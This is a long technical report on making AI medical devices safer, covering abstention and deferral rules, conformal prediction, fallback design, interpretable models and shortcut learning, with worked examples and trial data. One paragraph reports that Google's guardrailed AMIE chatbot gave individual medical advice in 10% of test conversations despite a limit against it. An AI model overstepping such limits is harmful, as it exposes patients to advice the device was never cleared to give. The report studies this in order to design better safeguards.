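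Two other studies seem to disagree about how common use problems are in recalls. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that software design was the stated cause of 42% of 162 recalls, while use error caused only two. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that problems with use were the most common type, affecting 12 of 43 recalled devices.

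Chen and colleagues counted the cause recorded for each recall, which comes mainly from the manufacturer, whereas Ren and colleagues counted all the problems reported for a device, whether or not they led to its recall. Neither study has a category for inputs the device was not designed for. If software accepts a child's scan and misreads it, one person might record a design fault, another a use error and a third a wrong output. How often such events happen is therefore unknown.

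### Language models that accept any text

These checks depend on the maker being able to describe a suitable input. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for one of the agency's advisory committees, explains why this is harder for generative devices. They can accept free text, or text mixed with images, in combinations that may never have come up during development. Uncertainty about the limits of their output can then make it hard to confirm the bounds of their intended use.

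"Out of distribution" is also harder to define for devices built on generative models. According to the paper, the datasets used to train these models are often so large that developers can't know everything in them. The company that builds the medical product usually didn't train the underlying model, so it may not have the training data it would need to measure how far an input is from that data.

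Suppose the insulin adviser had a chat window and a user typed "My sugar is 14". The message is in plain English and on the right topic, but it has no unit. A reading of 14 millimoles per litre is high and may call for insulin, while 14 milligrams per decilitre is dangerously low, and insulin could kill. "My son's sugar is 14" introduces a patient who may be a child. "My sugar is 14 and my chest feels tight" combines a request the device supports with a possible emergency it wasn't designed to handle.

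A maker can bring back ordinary input checks by using the language model only to fill in a form. The model would extract the glucose value, unit, time and patient's age from the conversation, and fixed rules would check each field before a separate program calculated the dose. UpDoc's insulin product similarly separates the conversation from the calculation. Extraction is the weak point, since the model could enter the wrong unit or miss the word "son". To catch such errors, the software could show the patient the completed form and look up the age in the medical record.

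Another option is a classifier that screens messages for topics outside the device's scope, but its errors build up over a conversation. If it wrongly stops 1% of suitable messages, and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 18% of suitable 20-message conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). It also needs to read the whole conversation, because a message such as "should I take the same again?" has no clear meaning by itself.

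Google's guardrailed AMIE chatbot was meant to withhold individual medical advice but gave it in 10% of its test conversations. A device with the same failure rate that held 10,000 conversations a month would go outside its scope in 1,000 of them. But the study tested a limit on the chatbot's answers rather than on patients' questions, and real patients might raise subjects that the study's prepared scenarios didn't cover.

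MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative devices before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For scope limits, closer monitoring would mean checking a sample of real conversations for requests the device should have refused. The maker can also enforce the most important limits outside the language model. If the dose calculator accepts only patients whose records show they are adults, a chatbot that wrongly discusses a child's diabetes can't obtain a dose for the child from the calculator. The software must also block any dose that didn't come from the calculator, because the chatbot could otherwise generate one itself.

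## What happens when a device declines to answer

A device that declines a case avoids giving a wrong answer, but the patient still needs care. Abstention means giving no answer, and deferral means passing the case to a named person or process. Coverage is the share of cases the device answers. If the insulin adviser answers 9,330 of 10,000 requests, its coverage is 93.3%. It abstains on the other 670 if it shows only "no recommendation available", and defers them if it sends them to the ward's on-call doctor.

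A device may decline to answer because the input fails a check, or because the input is suitable but the model is too likely to be wrong. In the second case, the maker has to decide how high the chance of error must be before the device declines.

### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the device's best answer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong answer and k the cost of declining, in the same units as L. Answering costs pL on average and declining costs k, so the device should answer only if pL < k, or

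p < k / L

Under Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, a device declines to answer when its estimated chance of error is above a set limit. The limit depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the limit is 1/20, or 5%. The device then answers when its estimated chance of error is 3% and declines when it is 8%.

The cost of declining can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule with a separate cost c(x) for each input x, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. If a referral costs twice as much at night as at noon because the specialist has to come in from home, the device should accept up to a 10% chance of error at night instead of 5%, and so answer more of the doubtful cases.

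Some errors can also be more serious than others. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a referral to a radiologist, and a false alarm is four times as bad. If q is the probability of a bleed and a referral counts as 1, the expected loss is 20q for reporting "no bleed" and 4(1 − q) for reporting "bleed". The software should report "no bleed" when q is below 5%, report "bleed" when q is above 75%, and refer everything in between.

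The software only has to identify which of the three ranges q falls in, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this point to justify methods that never estimate the probability. But a model that puts q at 3% when it is really 12% will still too often report a scan with a bleed as clear. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

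### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among answered cases changes as the device answers more cases, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores. "Risk" here means only that error rate, not the combination of the probability and severity of harm used in ISO 14971.

In an invented example, the head-scan software has a 1% chance of error on each of 600 scans, 4% on each of 250, 15% on each of 100 and 40% on each of the last 50. A referral carries a penalty of 1, and any error carries a penalty of 20.

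| Scans answered | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 520 |
| 850 | 85% | 16 | 1.9% | 470 |
| 950 | 95% | 31 | 3.3% | 670 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 51 | 5.1% | 1,020 |

Chow's rule gives 85% coverage, which has the lowest loss. The 5% limit applies to each scan, not to the average. If a maker only kept the average error rate below 5%, the device could answer 950 scans, with a loss of 670.

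Using the limit this way requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the model gives cases a 4% chance of error, it is wrong on about 4% of them. Drawing the curve doesn't require calibration, because the curve depends only on how the model ranks the cases. If the model is overconfident and gives the 100 scans in the third group a 4% chance of error instead of 15%, the curve looks much the same, but the software answers those scans and the cost rises from 470 to 670. The maker could avoid this by choosing the threshold from errors counted on test cases, which works as long as new patients resemble those cases.

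### What conformal prediction guarantees

A device that uses conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method sets a threshold that makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, and this rate is mathematically guaranteed even if the model is badly calibrated.

The developer takes n cases that played no part in training and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly. For an allowed miss rate α, the threshold t is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. For a new patient x, the device includes every answer y whose score is no higher than t:

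C(x) = { y : 1 − p_y(x) ≤ t }

With 99 cases and α = 10%, t is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A scan with a 95% probability of a bleed gets the single answer "bleed". A scan with probabilities of 60% and 40% gets both answers, and the software passes it to a radiologist.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer for at least 90% of new patients on average, provided that the new patients and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable. Exchangeable means roughly that nobody could tell from the data which group a case came from.

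Under a 90% guarantee, more than 10% of the answers the software gives can be wrong. Suppose that it gives a single answer for 600 of 1,000 scans and declines the other 400 by returning both possible answers, and that 100 of the 1,000 results leave out the correct answer. A result with both answers always includes the correct one, so all 100 errors fall among the 600 scans that the software answered, and 17% of those answers are wrong. The guarantee also applies to all patients together, rather than to each group. If only 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, the software could miss every bleed and still be right 95% of the time. A developer can prevent this by using data from patients who had bleeds to set a separate threshold for bleeds.

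The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the sets omit the correct answer for 6% of ordinary scans and 46% of difficult ones, such as scans taken after brain surgery. At a hospital where 10% of scans are difficult, the miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed. At a neurosurgical centre where 40% are difficult, it is 22%. The software would not show the difference, because misses can be counted only if someone checks the sets against the correct answers. Recalibrating on local cases restores the guarantee until the patients or equipment change again.

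### Learning to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed referral cost takes no account of how well the clinician will do on a particular case. Learning to defer adds this. Let m be the probability that the model is wrong about a case and h the probability that the clinician is. Answering costs mL and deferring costs hL + k, where k is now only the clinician's time and the delay. The device should defer if

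m − h > k / L

When k/L is 5%, the device refers a case with m = 12% and h = 2% to the clinician, but not one with m = 10% and h = 30%, which a plain 5% limit on m would have referred. In the Spanish consultation study, physicians and the AI assistant made some of the same spontaneous mistakes, which suggests that cases like the second are common.

Estimating h requires clinicians' decisions on many cases with a known diagnosis. Training is also difficult because the choice to defer is all or nothing, so a small change in the model usually changes no decisions and gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to train on a smooth substitute for the true objective that has the same best solution.

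#### CoDoC

In an early medical test from Google, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023. CoDoC is added to an existing diagnostic model and uses only that model's confidence score, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product that nobody is allowed to retrain.

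CoDoC learns from cases that include the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician in the score ranges where the clinician does better. Because cancers are rare in screening (243 of the 12,169 cases in the British training set), many cut-offs fit the data equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates to avoid picking one by chance.

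The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had originally assessed each woman, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred to that process, specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the radiologists without AI, and sensitivity was about the same (68.3% and 67.6%). The radiologists' workload fell by 66%. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false positives, though these specificities imply about 20%.

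For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial systems for reading chest X-rays. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results for the other two. A rule for deferring can't help much if the score doesn't distinguish the cases the model gets wrong from those the clinician gets wrong.

These results were all reconstructed from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical. The radiologists in those records were reading every mammogram. If they saw only the difficult third that CoDoC passed to them, they might become more suspicious or more tired, in which case the estimates of h would no longer apply.

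#### Later work

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Combining the two cut the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by 74–92%.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option to answering a case or passing it to a clinician alone. The system can also pass the case on with the AI's advice. The paper claims to be the first test of learning to defer on medical data with real human readings, since researchers usually simulate the readers. This seems to conflict with CoDoC, which used radiologists' recorded decisions, but it shows how little of this research has involved clinicians.

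Prospective trials have mostly tested simpler systems that route cases by the model's score alone. The software in MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, worked this way and did not estimate which cases radiologists tend to get wrong.

### Counting the refused patients

A device can look more accurate by declining more cases. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the device declines 30 of them and finds the disease in 63 of the other 70. It has detected the disease in 90% of the patients it assessed, but in only 63% of all the patients who have it.

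| What happens to the 30 refused patients | Patients found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| Nobody examines them | 63 of 100 | 63% |
| Half attend an examination, which finds every case | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| All attend an examination, which finds every case | 93 of 100 | 93% |

The device is the same in all four rows. A manufacturer that reports only the 90% leaves out the part of the result that depends on the clinic.

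The pivotal trial of IDx-DR shows how to apply this to a real device. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, and it is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*.

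In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the device gave a usable result for 819 of the 852 patients who had a reference diagnosis (96.1%). Among these, it detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%). But 10 of the 33 patients without a usable result also had more than mild disease. Including them changes the detection rate to 83% if nobody examined them and 88% if a specialist examined them all correctly.

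Refusals can also lead to unnecessary referrals for patients without the disease. Among those who received a result, the device correctly cleared 556 of 621 (89.5%). It declined to answer for another 23. If those 23 also went to a specialist, only 556 of 644 (86.3%) avoided an unnecessary referral.

With a refusal rate of 4%, the choice of method barely matters. The device kept refusals low by first helping the operator get good enough photographs. A separate algorithm checked the photographs within seconds and reported whether the problem was image quality or the area of the eye they showed. About 65% of patients needed only one set of four photographs. If the operator couldn't get good enough images, the device recommended drops to widen the pupils, which 24% of patients needed.

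### Refusals in Thai eye clinics

Google's retinal screening system ran into more problems in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it. Nurses had previously emailed photographs to a specialist and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer, while the software could give a result in minutes.

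Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The system refused images below a set quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

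The Thai figure of one fifth counts images, while the American trial's 4% counts patients after several attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the same kind of safeguard was a minor inconvenience in the American trial and a serious obstacle in Thailand. In Chow's terms, the Thai threshold reflected the harm of a wrong answer, but its k didn't include a day's lost wages.

Google changed the study protocol rather than the software's threshold. Rejected images had previously led to automatic referral. Under the new protocol, described in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), eye specialists reviewed these images together with the patient's medical records and referred only patients who needed it. Specialists can often interpret a photograph that the software can't, so they could settle many cases without the patient travelling.

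A later prospective study in Thailand followed the system's use in the national screening programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images. A regional specialist also checked every image as a precaution. The referral figure combines all these reasons, so it doesn't show how much of the specialists' work came from refusals.

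### Reporting only normal X-rays

Some devices are designed to decline most cases. They report a chest X-ray by themselves if it looks clearly normal and leave everything else to a radiologist. The error that matters most is a false "normal", because no radiologist looks at that X-ray.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran one such product for a year at five British hospital sites without letting its output affect care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, a coverage of about 20%. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

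Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still have read 50,661 of those. Among the patients who would have received an unreviewed normal report, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. In another British study, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a product called ChestLink reported 9,821 X-rays as normal, with 15 clinically significant misses, a rate of 0.15%, or about one in 650.

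Even with the right denominator, this rate can mislead because it depends on how many patients are ill. The table uses counts from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies. In these counts, a "normal" report is wrong if it misses any abnormality, however minor.

| Study | X-rays with an abnormality | Abnormal X-rays caught | "Normal" reports that were wrong |
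|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| Indian health system | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.1% |

In the Indian study, only one in 1,000 normal reports was wrong, yet the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Almost everyone was healthy, so a device that called every X-ray normal would have been wrong only three times in 1,000. A manufacturer should therefore report sensitivity alongside the share of normal reports that are wrong.

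Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They rated five of the 11 studies in their review at high risk of bias, and Vasilev was also the lead author of the most favourable large study.

Radiologists also miss abnormalities, so AI should not be held to a standard of zero misses. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a Danish study in which AI could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing reports. The study's lead researcher, Louis Plesner, still wanted a prospective test before wide use.

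The law differs between countries. ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, has European approval for autonomous reporting, but British radiation rules require a human to sign every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). In September 2026 the company Vara received European certification for autonomous reporting of mammograms, with at least one radiologist reading every examination that isn't clearly normal (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). Vara's product also monitors itself and the mammography equipment at each site. If the measurements go beyond preset limits, all examinations return to radiologists, according to PharmaShots' *Vara Gains CE Certification for Autonomous Breast Cancer Screening AI*.

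### Unequal refusals

Declining uncertain cases can raise a device's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found this in models that relied on a misleading association, such as the one between wolves and snowy backgrounds. Such a model can be confidently wrong about patients for whom the association doesn't hold. Declining uncertain cases then removes many of its correct answers about those patients and keeps its most confident mistakes.

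An invented example shows how the average hides this:

| | Group A (900 patients) | Group B (100 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the device answers every case | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 87% |
| Answered after it declines uncertain cases | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Correct among those answers | 776 (97%) | 30 (50%) | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, while the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 47. Group B also has a higher refusal rate, 40% compared with 11%.

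Jones and colleagues say abstention can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before it declines any cases. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, identifies accuracy when the model answers every case as a strong predictor of how large the gap between groups will become. The main remedy is therefore a better model. A stricter threshold for group B wouldn't help much, because the wrong answers in that group are the confident ones, and a stricter threshold would remove them last.

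Another reply is that refusal isn't necessarily a disadvantage. If all 40 refused patients in group B see a good specialist the same day, they may get better care than the 60 whom the device answers. If they have to travel to another town, they are worse off because the model works badly for them. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only among answered cases and left the downsides of abstention to later research, so their results can't show which outcome is more common.

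The IDx-DR trial gives a reason to check whether devices refuse some groups of patients more often than others. Black participants made up 28% of the patients with a complete result and 47% of those without one. People aged 65 or over made up 31% of the patients with a complete result and 48% of those without. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race or average age, only by the state of the eye's lens, which cataracts make cloudy. The incomplete group also includes 40 people who lacked a reference diagnosis, so the figures don't measure the device's refusals alone. A manufacturer could settle the question by publishing, for each group, the share of patients the device refused and the share of those refused who eventually got a diagnosis.

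### Designing the fallback

When a device declines to answer, care returns to a fallback, which is a safe state or manual procedure. The fallback's design must specify who receives the case, how soon they must act, and what they and the patient are told. The times below are illustrative.

| Device | Who receives the case | How soon | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin adviser | The ward's on-call doctor | Before the next dose is due, or within minutes if glucose is dangerously high | "No dose calculated: no kidney result since Monday", with recent glucose readings |
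| Head-scan software | The duty radiologist | As soon as a scan flagged for bleeding | "Not analysed: the patient moved during the scan" |
| Retinal screening | A remote eye specialist | Within a week | The photographs, the medical record and which eye was unreadable |

When a device declines to answer, staff need to know why so they can decide what to do next. They can retake a blurred photograph, but an expert needs to assess a sharp one that the model can't classify. For the head-scan software, the scan's position in the queue matters as much as the message. If a scan the software couldn't analyse stays in its ordinary place while flagged scans move ahead, a patient who may be bleeding waits longer.

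It is harder to decide whether the device should show its tentative answer, because that answer has already failed the device's reliability check and clinicians may follow it anyway. The safer default is for clinicians to first read the case without it, unless tests show that they do better when they can see it.

Someone also has to be free to take the cases the device declines. If each of the insulin adviser's 670 monthly refusals takes a doctor 10 minutes, they add up to 112 hours a month. A faulty scanner or a change in the format of laboratory results could also make a device decline every case for a day, so the ward needs enough staff and practice to work without it.

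The case should stay open until a named person accepts it, and move to someone else if nobody does in time. The device must never release the answer it withheld just because nobody has responded. The hospital can then measure how long patients waited when the device declined their cases, and what share of them got a final result. Without that share, nobody can tell whether the sensitivity in the earlier example is 63% or 93%.

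Patients need to know that no result doesn't mean a normal result. Before they leave, they should be given an appointment or a date by which they will hear, and told which symptoms should bring them back sooner. Patients who receive an automatic "normal" also need a way to be reassessed. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is clear. They propose that reports be labelled as AI-produced, that clinicians can ask a radiologist to look again, and that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal.

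That sample has to be large, because at the miss rate in Storey's trial, 1,000 X-rays would include two or three significant misses, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled.

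## Models, training objectives and output limits that reduce failures

Confirmation steps, input checks and referrals deal with a model that can make mistakes. A manufacturer can also make dangerous errors rarer or smaller by choosing a different model, training it for a different goal or restricting its outputs.

### Using no model, or a narrower one

The simplest choice is to leave out the learned model. Hospitals have long dosed insulin from written protocols, and a program can follow one exactly, using the patient's glucose and weight to look up the dose. A protocol leaves out many differences between patients, so it will suit some of them badly. But a pharmacist can read the whole protocol, and a tester can run every combination of inputs.

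A learned model should therefore have to beat the protocol by a clear margin. Suppose that in the hypothetical adviser's 10,000 monthly recommendations, the protocol would produce 60 dangerous overdoses and the model 50. Since 20% of overdoses cause injury, the model would prevent two injuries a month. But if a change in the ward's patients raised the model's error rate from 0.5% to 0.7% without affecting the protocol's, the model would produce 70 overdoses and the protocol would be safer.

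Complex models are sometimes barely more accurate than simple ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack from a health survey of 442,067 Americans. With the features suitable for screening, logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted answers, had an AUROC of 0.841, and the best of the ten, a large pre-trained model for tabular data, reached 0.844.

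*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) reports that a simple model, learned from data under constraints that clinicians helped to set, substantially outperformed the existing score for hospital fall risk, and that an unconstrained model did better still.

A narrower model is a compromise. The insulin software could use a learned model only to estimate how strongly a patient responds to insulin, reject estimates outside a plausible range, and calculate the dose with a fixed formula. Or the software could cover only adults with stable kidney function. Either change leaves the model fewer ways to cause an overdose, but excluded patients would still need their dose set another way.

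### Models that people can read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

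In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, even though they survived because of their hospital treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed that error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't see whether the networks had learned others, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same error about asthma, but as a single visible number that they could change.

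#### Additive models

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs.

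In an invented example, the baseline log-odds of death are −2.1, being 85 years old adds 0.35 and having asthma subtracts 0.22. An 85-year-old without asthma has log-odds of −1.75, a predicted risk of 14.8%. With asthma, the log-odds are −1.97 and the predicted risk is 12.2%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the prediction for the patient with asthma to 14.8% and doesn't change predictions for patients without asthma.

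*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for making such edits. In a pneumonia model, the tool set the asthma effect to average risk, which the paper calls conservative because the true risk may be higher than average. The model's predicted risk jumped by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87, and the tool replaced the jump with a steady rise from 81 to 87.

Whoever reads the curves must know which ones are wrong. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports many more effects of treatment in hospital data. In the pneumonia records, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. In intensive care data from three decades, patients with severely high blood sodium appeared to be at lower risk than those with moderately high sodium,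 probably because they received more aggressive treatment. Lengerich and colleagues say any accurate model trained on these data will learn this pattern.

Whether such a curve needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unedited pneumonia model is right for an insurer estimating how many patients will die under usual care, but it is wrong for deciding who gets that care. A manufacturer therefore can't tell from test accuracy alone which terms to edit. An edit that makes the model safer may lower its measured accuracy, because the test data contain the same effects of treatment.

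#### Monotonic constraints

Designers can also rule out some errors before training. A monotonic constraint forces the output to move in only one direction as an input changes. If d(g, z) is the recommended insulin dose for glucose g and other inputs z, the constraint is

d(g₁, z) ≤ d(g₂, z) whenever g₁ < g₂

so the dose never rises as glucose falls. For a model built from decision trees, the training program can enforce this by discarding any split that would give the branch with higher glucose a lower dose, and by holding later splits within the same bounds. For an additive model, the developer can instead level out any dips in the glucose curve after training.

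This passes the earlier test for inherently safe design, but the protection is narrow. A model that recommended 60 units to every patient would satisfy the constraint. A constraint also can't recover information that treatment has hidden. If risk should rise with sodium but falls in the data, the constrained curve will typically be flat and will still understate the danger to an untreated patient.

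#### The cost in accuracy

The evidence suggests that models for many medical datasets can be readable without losing accuracy, though this isn't true for all tabular data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that people always have to trade accuracy for readability, while *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* starts from the view that they often do.

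On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs reached an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best tree-based method. Neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model recovered most of that gap. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In the heart attack survey, the additive model's AUROC of 0.843 was within 0.001 of the best, and it scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the pre-trained model took 19 minutes.

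A broader and more recent ranking is less favourable. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 general datasets that rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess.

| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine (additive, readable) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
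| TabPFN-3.5 (pre-trained) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pre-trained) | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 157-point lead means LightGBM would beat the readable model on about 71% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular, with a 703-point lead, would beat it on about 98%. These are not medical datasets, and the heart attack survey shows that different models can perform about equally well when the data contain limited information about the outcome. Still, pre-trained models have improved quickly, and a manufacturer can no longer cite older comparisons as proof that choosing a readable model does not reduce performance.

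The choice of readable model also matters. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For predicting a category, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't show which would perform best, so a developer has to try several.

None of these comparisons measures injuries. If a readable model makes 55 dangerous dosing errors a month and an opaque one makes 50, the readable model is safer only if reading it lets someone find and remove more than five of its errors. That is plausible when the data contain an error like the asthma one, but less plausible when clinicians have already checked the inputs and the curves look sensible.

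### Removing learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, much as snow in the background can predict that a photo shows a wolf. In medical images, shortcuts can come from the scanner, the way staff take the image, the mix of patients or a hospital's routines, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026).

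#### Early chest X-ray studies

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana.

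Much of the higher figure came from the network recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by where the X-ray was taken gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that information is useless, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A separate network identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9% of X-rays from each site. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), notes that the metal markers showing left and right often differed between sites, which made the hospital trivial to identify.

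Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which the two hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. A network trained on these sets did about as well in Indiana as on test data from the original hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, results improved at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. Balancing the disease rate across sites is therefore an easy way to make this shortcut less useful, although it doesn't address other shortcuts.

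A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A model could therefore use any difference between the sources to predict who was infected. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the left or right marker on an image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19.

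DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including logistic regression on features from a pre-trained network, but the loss in performance was no smaller. They warn that testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that exist there too. For example, if infected patients at both hospitals are more often men, a model that detects sex will appear to detect the infection.

#### Foundation models

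Foundation models learn from very large, varied collections of data before anyone adapts them to a particular task. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found shortcuts in these models despite that variety.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one finding, such as a lung mass, to a normal chest X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. They tested four existing models, including two foundation models, and all four changed their scores for other findings. The foundation model Ark+ relied on shortcuts least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding. The models had apparently learned that sicker patients tend to have more of every problem.

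Some of the apparent shortcuts in this test may be correct answers, because the generator sometimes added conditions the researchers hadn't asked for. For most other conditions, 35–50% of the images meant to show them also showed an enlarged heart, and a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was correct.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its AUROC improved by 3–19% on internal tests and by 1–11% on external tests for five of six conditions. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the model learned a slight reverse shortcut, scoring a finding too low when another was present.

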